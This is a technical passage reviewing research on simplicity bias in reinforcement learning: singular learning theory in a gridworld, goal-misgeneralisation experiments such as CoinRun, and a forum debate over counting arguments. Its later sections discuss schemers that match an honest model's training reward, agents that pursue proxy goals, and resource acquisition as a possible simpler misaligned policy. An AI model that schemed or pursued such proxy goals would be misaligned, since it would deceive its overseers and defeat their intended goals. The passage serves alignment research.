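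Extrapolation was less consistent on the quadcopter. The controller had one simulated second to reach a height of 1 metre and hover there. It trained from seven positions at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres and was tested from positions at 0.5 metres. Of five test flights, three ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and one ended at 0.88 metres. The fifth ended at 0.50 metres, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at more than 3 metres per second. Razin and colleagues describe extrapolation in both problems as near-perfect, judging by the average cost relative to the non-extrapolating controller. That comparison is generous because they trained the reference controller to fail, instead of using one that does nothing, like the baseline in the theorems. Extrapolation also weakened as the starting positions moved further from those in training.

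The quadcopter controller also coped well with starting positions at new horizontal distances, which is hard to explain with the theory because an uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down and doesn't visit such places. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration. Another possible explanation is that a ReLU network's architecture biases it towards giving similar outputs to similar inputs, a bias that a linear controller lacks. For networks, the states visited and the parameter-function map probably both matter, and these experiments don't separate their effects.

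### What exact gradients leave out

Razin and colleagues assumed that the learner knows the system and can differentiate the cost through it. In reinforcement learning, the learner usually can't do this and has to estimate the gradient from its own noisy trials. The span argument still holds. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to the control Kx, the gradient of the log-probability of a control u is (u − Kx)xᵀ divided by the noise variance, so its rows are still multiples of the visited state x. However, the set of visited states changes.

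The effect of the noise depends on where it enters. *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) adds noise to the control at one randomly chosen step and computes the state at that step without noise, so the gradient estimate involves only states that the noiseless controller would reach. Ordinary REINFORCE draws a random action at every step, and the noise moves the state in new directions.

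In the two-axis example, exploration noise removes the tie. Noise of standard deviation σ at every step adds σ² times the sum of the squared entries of A + K to the expected cost, and only the perfectly extrapolating controller minimises that cost. But the added term can act slowly. When the axes stay in place and σ = 0.1, gradient flow brings the squared error on e1 below 1% after about 0.9 units of time, while the squared error on e2 takes about 17 units to halve. A run that stops when the training task looks solved would still have almost no control on the second axis. With exploration noise, extrapolation therefore depends on how long training lasts rather than on which of several optima training reaches.

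A penalty on control effort can also remove the tie between optimal controllers. Razin and colleagues show that in the cyclic system, with R equal to the identity and an infinite horizon, the best controller no longer brings the state to zero at once but multiplies its length by about 0.38 at each step. The state therefore passes through every axis, and the optimal K is unique. In the system that leaves the axes in place, infinitely many controllers remain optimal even with this penalty.

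Later research has mostly avoided the question of ties. For example, *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) assumes that the starting states cover every direction, which is the assumption that Razin and colleagues dropped. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) contains the closest later comparison of the two kinds of training. It used two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, each with 100 units and the same initial weights. One learned by policy gradient to bring a moving mass to rest at a target while observing only the mass's position. The other learned by supervised imitation of a network that could already do the task, on random inputs that did not depend on its own outputs.

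The network trained by policy gradient improved in three stages. It first learned to push against the current position, which makes the mass swing ever more widely. By the end of a plateau, it had learned to infer the mass's velocity from past positions, and then it refined its control. The imitating network's performance on the real task worsened sharply partway through training and later recovered, while its imitation error improved only slightly. Yet both networks finished with similar control rules, measured by how strongly each responded to position and velocity.

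In this experiment, self-generated data changed the course of learning but barely changed the final result. That fits the linear theory reasonably well, because the starting positions and velocities covered a whole square around the target and left little undetermined. The comparison also reduces each network to two numbers, so it could miss differences in how the networks respond to situations far from the task. The network learned a crude rule first and a more elaborate one later. This order is separate evidence about simplicity, and it does not depend on ties at the end of training.

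## A gridworld test of learning from simple to complex policies

The network that Ger and Barak trained by policy gradient learned a crude rule first and refined it later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why training might run in that order and tests it on a network that learns to find cheese in a small grid. The theory extends singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of Bayesian learning, from labelled data to rewards. It comes closer than the work discussed above to the posterior over whole policies that the argument in Belrose and Pope's footnote requires.

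### A posterior over policy parameters

Let R(θ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ. Its regret is G(θ) = R_max − R(θ), where R_max is the highest return any parameters achieve. Elliott and colleagues start from a prior density φ(θ) and convert regret into probability with the rule Levine used for rewards. If the regret were known exactly, the weight of θ after n episodes would be φ(θ) exp(−nG(θ)). This has the same form as the posterior q* over policies, with 1/n in place of the KL coefficient β, so each new episode makes the weights favor low-regret parameters more strongly.

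The regret has to be estimated from episodes, and most of those come from earlier versions of the policy. A plain average over them would describe the old policies instead of the candidate θ. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. If policy θ_i produced episode τ_i, their estimate is

G_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i [q_θ(τ_i) / q_θi(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

Here q_θ(τ) is the probability that policy θ produces episode τ, and g(τ) is the best possible expected return from the episode's starting situation minus the return it actually earned. The environment's share of the probability cancels in the ratio, which leaves the product, over all steps, of the candidate's action probabilities divided by the old policy's. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the candidate gives each action a probability of 0.5 where the old policy gave it 0.25. The episode's weight is then 2^10, or 1,024. On average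 G_n(θ) equals G(θ) whichever policies collected the data, though a few heavily weighted episodes can make it very noisy. The posterior is

p(θ | data) = φ(θ) exp(−nG_n(θ)) / Z.

The gradient of G_n gives a REINFORCE update with importance weights, so the posterior and the training algorithm at least share an objective.

### Complexity as a shrinking volume

The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the LLC at a local minimum θ* of the loss using V(ε), the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at θ*. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

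With a single parameter and a loss of θ², the values of θ with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. Their volume is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of θ⁴ is flatter around its minimum and has λ = 1/4. Adding a second parameter that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged. If a model has d parameters and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters that a solution constrains, with flat directions counting for less. The network in the cheese experiment has about 197,000 parameters (counted from the layer sizes in the paper's appendix), so a solution that constrained all of them would have an LLC of about 99,000. The experiment's estimates are all below 1,000.

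Of the three kinds of simplicity Carlsmith distinguishes, the LLC is closest to the number of parameters a network uses for its algorithm, rather than to program length or how abruptly behaviour changes with the input. It also depends on the training episodes, because a parameter that affects only situations outside training can vary without changing the loss.

### The free energy formula

The factor exp(−nG) barely penalises parameter settings whose extra regret is below 1/n, and it all but eliminates settings far above that. The posterior weight around a minimum θ* is therefore roughly exp(−nG_n(θ*)) times the volume of settings with extra regret below 1/n, which is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that weight is the free energy,

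F = nG_n(θ*) + λ log n + smaller terms,

with natural logarithms throughout. The lower the free energy of a region, the more probability it has. Elliott and colleagues proved this formula for rewards by extending Watanabe's argument to episodes from a changing policy.

Compare a simple policy with regret G_1 and LLC λ_1 to a better but more complex one with regret G_2 and LLC λ_2. Their free energies are equal when n(G_1 − G_2) = (λ_2 − λ_1) log n, so the switch comes at the n* that solves

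n* / log n* = (λ_2 − λ_1) / (G_1 − G_2).

Most of the probability is on the simple policy until the number of episodes exceeds n*, when it shifts to the better one. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

Elliott and colleagues estimated mean LLCs of 28.4 and 126.2 for the first two phases of their experiment. If the regret gap between two such policies were 0.01, a value assumed for illustration rather than measured, the right-hand side would be about 9,775 and n* would be near 114,000 episodes. With a gap of 0.001, the switch would come at about 1.4 million episodes.

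When there are three solutions, the middle one may never have the most probability. It does only if the switch into it comes before the switch out of it, which requires

(λ_2 − λ_1) / (G_1 − G_2) < (λ_3 − λ_2) / (G_2 − G_3).

Otherwise the posterior jumps straight from the simplest solution to the best one. This condition follows from the formula, although Elliott and colleagues do not state it explicitly.

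They drew two predictions about ordinary training. Regret should stay on plateaus and then fall suddenly, and the LLC should rise with each fall.

### Mouse, cheese and corner

The environment is a 13 by 13 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 11 by 11 open cells. A mouse and a piece of cheese start in different cells. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Reaching the cheese at step T earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor, and running out of time earns nothing. The cheese lies in a random cell with probability α, and in the top-left corner otherwise. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could compute each policy's regret exactly.

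The policy was a 15-layer convolutional network followed by a small feedforward network, and its input was the whole grid. The training algorithm was plain REINFORCE without a baseline. Each gradient step used 9,600 new episodes, and a full run took 8,138 steps.

The policies that appeared during training fell into a few recognisable types. Three of them mattered most:

- In the drifting phase (phase 1 in the paper), the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
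- In the corner phase (phase 2b), the mouse heads for the top-left corner by a shortest path and goes through the cheese if it can do so on the way.
- In the cheese phase (phase 3), the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, which is optimal.

The corner phase also had a variant that ignores the cheese and a rare one that is optimal in only half of the grid. Software assigned a policy to a phase when its distance from the ideal version of that phase was less than 15% of the largest possible distance. The cutoff could not be much higher, because above 16% the software detected the corner phase too early.

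Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve settings, with α between 0.4 and 0.7 and γ of 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. All the networks entered the drifting phase early, but how long they stayed there depended on the setting. A straight-line fit predicted the number of gradient steps before the corner phase to within about 9%. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the fit gives about 990 steps.

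Some networks skipped the corner phase. With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, all the networks went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some of them skipped the corner phase.

The researchers estimated LLCs for 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the settings that produced the largest share of runs with two transitions. Software detected all three phases in 23 of them. The mean estimate was 28.4 in the drifting phase (SD 5.7), 126.2 in the corner phase (SD 47.0) and 328.7 in the cheese phase (SD 85.2). Consistent with both predictions, regret fell sharply at the transitions while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

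The Euclidean norm of all the weights rose steadily from about 70 to about 77, rather than in steps. In Razin and colleagues' linear systems, too, the norm was a poor predictor of the solution policy gradient reached.

### A slow simplification after learning

In the second half of the cheese phase, the LLC drifted down again, although the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving towards simpler representations of the same solution. Co-author Daniel Murfet had expected something similar for supervised learning. In a comment on the forum page *Is restricting human agency fine if humans have little control*, he recalls using the free energy formula in mid-2023 to predict stages with a nearly constant loss and a falling LLC. He reports one such stage in language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression.

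This decline may be the experiment's most direct sign of a simplicity bias among solutions that score the same. The transitions between phases don't test for one, because the later policy always earns more. But the decline mostly reflects a change between parameter settings that produce nearly the same behaviour, whereas the dispute over scheming is about policies that behave differently outside training. The network may also have changed which of the many shortest paths to the cheese it takes, but nobody has reported whether it did.

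### Can the formula explain the plateaus?

Elliott and colleagues tested the direction of the changes, but they did not calculate when the posterior would switch and compare that with the training runs. The grid is small enough to make a rough comparison. The returns and regrets below were calculated for this report and are averages over all starting positions for ideal versions of the three phases, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

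| Phase | Average return | Regret | Mean LLC estimate from Elliott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.351 | 0.513 | 28.4 |
| Corner | 0.490 | 0.373 | 126.2 |
| Cheese | 0.864 | 0 | 328.7 |

The regret gap between drifting and corner is about 0.14, so n* is about 6,100 episodes, less than one batch. The networks took about 990 batches, or 9.5 million episodes.

That mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because n* depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the gap ten times larger and reduce n* to less than a tenth of its value. Training would hardly change, because the networks learned with Adam, which rescales its steps when all gradients grow by the same factor. An episode of training therefore can't count as exactly one unit of n. Elliott and colleagues relate the two only loosely and say that the precise relationship is an open question.

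The condition for the middle phase to appear does not depend on units, because a change of scale multiplies both sides equally. The left side is 97.75/0.139, or about 700, and the right side is 202.5/0.373, or about 540. The condition fails, so the formula's leading terms predict that the posterior never settles on the corner phase, yet 23 of 25 networks settled there at this setting. In an appendix, Elliott and colleagues also reject the hypothesis that the LLC is a linear function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001). The sign of their test statistic means that the LLC rose more per unit of return gained in the first transition than in the second, which again implies that the middle phase should disappear.

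The smaller terms that the formula leaves out could explain the mismatch with the theory. At the point where drifting and cheese tie, the corner phase has a free energy about 140 units too high. Modest differences in steepness or prior density could add up to that across well over a hundred pinned-down directions in parameter space. But then the omitted terms, rather than the LLC, would determine the outcome.

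The plateaus may instead come from the dynamics of gradient descent. In the drifting phase, a mouse directly below the cheese still goes left half the time, and it would earn more by going up more often. Drifting is therefore not a local minimum of regret among policies, whereas the formula compares local minima. A network that ignores the position of the cheese may need many steps to start using it. That would produce a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, even without a posterior that favours simple policies. The LLC would also rise, since a policy that reacts to more features of the situation constrains more parameters.

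The effect of α also fits the posterior account badly. Drifting does worse than the corner phase by 0.187 per episode when the cheese is in a random cell, and by only 0.068 when it is in the corner. So if the LLCs stay about the same, raising α should make the switch happen earlier, but in the fit, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays it by about 200 steps.

Starting a sampler for the full posterior at a trained cheese-seeking network, with a small n, could separate the two accounts. If the posterior favours simple policies when there is little data, the sampled policies should go back to drifting. If they keep seeking the cheese, the plateaus probably come from the training dynamics, although the sampler may instead be too slow to leave its starting point, which is always a concern with such methods.

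### How far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody can compute the LLC of a network this size exactly, so Elliott and colleagues estimate it with a random walk that starts at the trained parameters. Each step follows the regret gradient, adds noise and pulls the parameters back towards the start. The estimate is the average extra regret along the walk multiplied by a constant, which they set to 1,000.

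An estimate of 328.7 means that the sampled networks lost about 0.33 of return on average, or 38% of the 0.864 that the ideal policy earns. The corresponding losses are 26% in the corner phase and 8% in the drifting phase. The LLC is defined for vanishingly small increases in loss, and these are much larger. Regret also has a ceiling, because a policy can't lose more return than it has. With the constant at 1,000, the estimate could not exceed about 350 for a drifting policy, against about 860 for a cheese-seeking one, so some of the stepwise rise in the estimates may come from the method. The ceiling can't explain all of it, because the share of return lost also rises from phase to phase.

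Elliott and colleagues warn that, because regret has a ceiling, a sampler can spend most of its time at regret typical of an arbitrary policy. Supervised learning suffers less from this because its usual loss has no upper limit. They chose settings meant to avoid this problem and the opposite one, in which the sampler's walk improves the network and so trains it further. The second problem could happen if drifting is not a true minimum.

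These difficulties also arise outside reinforcement learning. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known values of the coefficient, it can be hard to tell whether the random walks have converged. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that the estimate marks learning stages in small transformers, but that at large scale nobody has distinguished it from the Fisher information, which Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used to measure sensitivity to parameter changes. The safest reading of the cheese-network results is that later policies are more fragile under random changes to their parameters. This fragility is a kind of complexity, but it is less clear whether it is the kind in Watanabe's theorem.

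### What the theorem requires

The proof needs optimal policies to earn the optimal return almost every time. The revised version requires that no possible episode return more than the best expected return from its starting situation. This replaces a first formulation in which the researcher Edmund Lau found an error. Deterministic environments, including the grid, meet the condition. The gamble in the earlier discussion of inference does not, because a lucky gamble returned 0 while the best expected return was −5, from the safe action. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond this condition will take new techniques, so for now the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose tools or opponents respond at random in ways that affect its return.

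Several other conditions fail even in the grid. The theorem requires the network's output to be a smooth (real analytic) function of its parameters, but the experiment used ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters is exactly optimal, whereas a network that ends in a softmax gives every action some probability and can only get close. Finally, the proof assumes that the policies collecting the data converge to one that is not optimal, whereas a successful run approaches an optimal one. The formula may still hold for the grid, but the experiment tests only an analogy with the theorem.

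The largest gap is between the Bayesian posterior and SGD. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that theory supports the learning coefficient only for Bayesian methods. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual way to connect the two, which is to treat the neighbourhoods SGD passes through as if they were candidates in Bayesian model selection. It presents this as a proposal with considerable empirical support, all of it from networks trained without rewards.

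Linear control shows that the free energy can fail to predict which optimal policy training finds. In the two-axis system where the axes swap, a controller is optimal when it brings the first axis to zero, which fixes two of its four numbers. Every optimal controller then has an LLC of exactly 1, whatever it does on the second axis, so the leading terms of the free energy are the same for all of them. Policy gradient nevertheless ended at one particular response to the second axis, because of the states that earlier controllers had visited. The importance weights are meant to remove that kind of dependence, which also removes the cause of the bias that Razin and colleagues found.

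In a forum essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the author doubts that Watanabe's formula describes real networks even when learning is Bayesian. The author accepts the theorem for a fixed network and unlimited data, but in the worst case the approximation needs a number of samples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The cheese networks trained on about 78 million episodes per run, or about 400 per parameter. In one of the essay's examples, a network that learns modular addition, a different approximation from physics correctly predicts the free energy, and no single basin around a minimum accounts for it. The author finds the second example particularly damning. When a large weight matrix is approximated by a product of two lower-rank matrices, the formula wrongly predicts even how the free energy grows with the amount of data. The author still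 values the measurements. On this view, LLC estimates can be informative about learning even though Watanabe's formula fails to explain them, which fits the grid results rather well.

### The missing function prior

This result is quite different from Mingard and colleagues' finding for supervised learning. In the supervised studies, the prior over functions alone determines the odds between two functions that fit the data. In the free energy formula, the prior over parameters contributes only a constant-order term, which λ log n eventually outweighs as n grows.

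Both approaches measure volume in parameter space, but the function prior counts settings across the whole space, while the LLC is the rate at which the volume around one solution shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Suppose solution A fills a volume of n^(−3) at tolerance 1/n, and solution B fills 10^(−6) n^(−2). B has the lower LLC, but A has more volume until n reaches a million. Networks that start from random parameters and train for a limited time could well be in the range where A has more volume. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms can be important when n is low, but leave them aside.

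Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether policy-gradient training resembles a draw from the function prior. The LLC study's 25 networks are far too few for the kind of comparison Mingard and colleagues made with SGD, and most of the networks ended at the same optimum. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, in this grid or a larger environment.

### Simpler policies that nobody intended

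Elliott and colleagues think that the trade-off between regret and complexity is important for alignment. On what they call the standard view, early policies are rough versions of later ones, and a policy that falls short of the optimum just needs more training. On their view, an early policy can work in a fundamentally different way. If the intended policy is optimal but complex, the posterior can favour a simpler, misaligned policy with a regret gap of δG as long as its LLC is lower by more than

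(n / log n) × δG.

In the run they illustrate, stopping training at about checkpoint 2,000 would have left a mouse that runs to the corner, when a designer might have wanted it to seek the cheese. They describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues something other than the intended goal in new situations, as arguably an example of this. Reward models (networks trained on human preferences to score answers) may pick up a simple rule such as "longer is better" for the same reason. Their last example is more speculative. For an agent trained in many environments, acquiring resources everywhere might be a simpler policy than one tailored to each environment, and the posterior could favour it even if it earned somewhat less reward.

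The inequality limits how much lower complexity can favor a misaligned policy. If we count every episode in a full run, n is about 78 million and n/log n is about 4.3 million. A misaligned policy that lost 0.001 of return per episode would then need an LLC about 4,300 lower than the intended policy's to be favored, while the cheese-seeking policy's entire LLC was about 330. The episode count is only a rough proxy for n, as the timing of the transitions showed, but the direction is clear enough. Long training makes policies that lose measurable reward unlikely, so most of the risk comes from stopping training early or from policies that lose almost no reward.

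A schemer is by hypothesis in the last group, since it earns the same training reward as an honest model. With no regret gap, the leading terms differ only by the difference in LLC multiplied by log n. If one of the two had an LLC lower by 10, then at n = 78 million its odds would be higher by a factor of n^10, or about 10^79. So if training followed this posterior, it would almost always produce whichever model is simpler by this measure, even if the difference in complexity were small. Nobody has estimated the LLC of a schemer and an honest model that earn the same reward, and the formula gives no reason to expect either to be lower.

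The closest thing in the experiment is a set of LLC estimates that use only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret. The estimate often jumped or changed slope when a network moved from one policy to the other, a change that regret in those episodes could not have shown. But these estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those on the full mixture of episodes. Elliott and colleagues think better sampler settings might reduce the noise. The current estimates do not reliably show which of the two policies is simpler.

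## Agents that learn a simpler goal than the intended one

In the cheese grid, most of the mice ran to the corner for a while before they learned to seek the cheese. If the reward is rarely or never anywhere else during training, an agent may keep the simpler goal until training ends. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that kept a simpler goal in this way in several video games. One of the games, CoinRun, later became evidence in the dispute over counting arguments.

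### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a convolutional network, which saw only pixels, for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. In the test levels they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

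The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment to test their company's own remedy. Their figures show that the result is difficult to score, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. Their ordinary agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that just kept moving right, with some jumps, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did 3.6 points better because it avoided enemies and got stuck less often. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the agents may have had a slight tendency to move towards the coin.

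When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes another replication, in which training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Was the learned goal simpler?

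When the coin is always at the right, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward, so a simplicity bias could determine which one the agent learns. "Go right" looks simpler by two of the measures discussed earlier. Its description is shorter because it doesn't have to define a coin. It also varies less with the input, because moving the coin doesn't change what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy (a goal that coincides with the intended one in training) when the proxy is easier to learn. They suggested that it may be easier because it uses features that are simpler or that the network's inductive biases favour more, or because it is rewarded more often than the intended goal. They measured neither property. The first reason is partly true by definition, like Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity", because a network's inductive biases are what make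 some features easier for it to learn.

Researchers guessed some of the proxies in advance. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed a maze with the goal in a fixed location as a way to produce this kind of failure. Matthew Barnett had also proposed a game with keys and chests. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the maze, a mouse trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. These guesses were predictions, but they don't show which measure of simplicity explains why agents learn these proxies.

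It is harder to say that the keys-and-chests agents learned a simpler goal than the intended one. An agent needs a key to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In test levels, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward. Occasionally they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the on-screen inventory display. The intended behaviour, opening chests and fetching keys when needed, can be described about as briefly as what the agents did. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were attractive because the agent comes across them more often than it gets rewards, an explanation that does not involve description length.

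### What the network sees most easily

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way. Colour may be a simpler feature than shape, but this result alone does not establish that.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the game's images to 64 by 64 pixels before the network sees them erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a cleaner version with small mazes and pure colours, then trained over 1,000 agents. A competent agent could reach a goal in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

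Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the first 100 agents to find a yellow line and varied only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow object through either colour channel. They think that each agent relied mainly on one of the two channels, more or less arbitrarily. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. Across agents, the preference between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

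This is compatible with a draw from the function prior. "Follow the red channel" and "follow the green channel" have equally long descriptions, so a simplicity bias predicts an even split between runs. With the game's original textured backgrounds the split was uneven, probably because the textures contain unequal amounts of each colour, which program length does not account for. Some agents were also very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was fully competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with ten runs per setting would almost certainly miss such an agent.

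In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied how visible a dish was to agents in one of their mazes. The training levels nearly always put the cheese on the dish. The network received the maze as a stack of yes/no grids, with one grid for the cheese and one or more identical grids for the dish. With a single dish grid, agents were fairly good at seeking the cheese even when training seldom separated the two objects. Extra copies made agents much more likely to go for the dish.

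Suppose a linear model receives six copies of a grid marking the dish and one grid marking the cheese, all its weights start at zero, and the two objects always coincide. All seven grids are then identical, so gradient descent gives them equal weights, and the dish gets six times the total weight of the cheese. Supervised regression would divide the weight in the same way, so this effect is not specific to policy gradient. The copies barely change the length of the rule "go to the dish", so in this case agents followed the signal that was easier to pick up, not the shorter rule. Random networks would also respond more strongly to a signal repeated six times, so the function prior could still explain the result.

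### The critic and the first rewards

PPO is an actor-critic method, so the critic's estimates help determine which actions the update reinforces. The bias towards "go right" might therefore come from the critic, which learns by fitting returns, a task much closer to supervised learning than the actor's.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 CoinRun images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall in a typical episode. So the critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the actor had learned "go right". The actor did not simply copy the critic's proxy, but the critic could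 still have shaped what the actor learned, because the two shared convolutional layers. The corner-running mice in the cheese grid show that an agent can learn a simpler goal without a critic, since they were trained with plain REINFORCE.

The order in which an agent finds rewards could also explain why it learns to move right instead of seeking the coin. An untrained agent that happens to move far enough right gets the coin without having learned to recognise it. Policy gradient then raises the probability of the actions that led there, most of which were moves to the right. Once the agent reaches the end almost every time, nearly every episode earns what the critic predicts. The updates that might have taught it about coins then shrink, much as the pressure separating two good actions faded in the three-action example. On this account, the agent keeps the first rule that worked, and simplicity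 matters only to the extent that simple rules are learned first.

An experiment could test whether an agent learns the simpler goal because it learns that goal first or because training exerts a lasting pressure towards simplicity. Researchers could train an agent on random coin positions until it reliably seeks coins, then continue training with the coin always at the right. If the agent kept seeking coins, the order of learning would be the better explanation. If it gradually stopped responding to them, training would be favouring the simpler of two equally rewarded policies.

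### How many counterexamples an agent needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested how often training levels must distinguish the two goals. In their cheese-in-the-corner task, a mouse moves through a 13 by 13 maze with random walls. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels and in a random place in the rest. They trained agents with PPO and varied the share of levels with randomly placed cheese from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

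| Task | Study | Share of separating levels that mostly prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Langosco and colleagues | 2% (the smallest share above zero that they tried) |
| Cheese in the corner | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish, six dish grids | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | About 1% |

The 10% figure is surprisingly high. From the paper's settings, an agent in the corner task trained on roughly 1.6 million levels, so a 1% share gave it around 16,000 with the cheese placed at random, which was not enough to prevent the failure. The corner policy earns only slightly less than the intended one here, because the maximum return is 1 and failing in 1% of levels costs at most 0.01 on average. More generally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within ε of the best average return,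 and at most a fraction ε of the levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the result can be a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. They note that the theorem shows only that this can happen and doesn't model inductive bias.

Training for longer helped somewhat. In the dish task with a 0.1% share, agents trained past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped going to the dish. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of training worked less well than the remedy described next. These results could reflect a preference for the simpler policy that more data slowly overcomes, but slow learning from rare events would explain them equally well.

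The remedy changes the training levels and leaves the learner as it is. An automated adversary stores levels and replays those with the highest regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret exactly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the mouse trains on those levels more often. In the more flexible version, the adversary also makes altered copies of the levels it replays. When the adversary could compute regret exactly, this version prevented the failure at every nonzero share of levels with the cheese away from the corner that was tested, including one in 100,000.

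The policy sees the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. An ideal learner, which gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, therefore loses at most ε in every mixture of levels. In practice the adversary has to estimate regret, and in keys and chests a poor estimate made the flexible version do worse than ordinary training. Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret failed completely, because in the corner task the adversary filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese.

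Agents with the same kind of network and the same PPO updates learned to seek either the corner or the cheese, depending on the levels they trained on. Any simplicity bias in the algorithm was weak enough for a modest change in the data to override. None of these experiments isolates the effect of policy gradient, because the researchers didn't train the same networks by supervised imitation on the same levels.

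### The dispute over CoinRun and schemers

In an online forum exchange about counting arguments, one commenter used the 2% result to argue against the claim that we can't get what we train for because too many goals would perform well in training. Astronomically many strange rules would have matched the few randomised levels and done something else afterwards, yet the agents learned to go for the coin. The commenter attributed this to the other rules being more complicated.

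A rough calculation supports this. If 2% of 100,000 levels have a randomly placed coin, an agent could in principle keep running right and memorise 2,000 exceptions. Just listing those levels takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a description of a coin plausibly needs. Another commenter replied that the count should be weighted by the network's prior, and that unwanted generalisations still far outweigh the intended ones. The first commenter asked why image classifiers and language assistants work at all if that is true.

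Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the CoinRun example could not test the argument about schemers, because CoinRun agents are nowhere near able to scheme. In his view, counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and whatever happens to fill the blank becomes the goal. As in Carlsmith's argument, almost any such goal would lead a capable AI to perform well in training. Byrnes accepted that if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, though perhaps only infinitesimally. The first commenter conceded that their remarks had assumed networks favour policies that are quick to compute, and that they needed to think more about policies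 already capable of deception.

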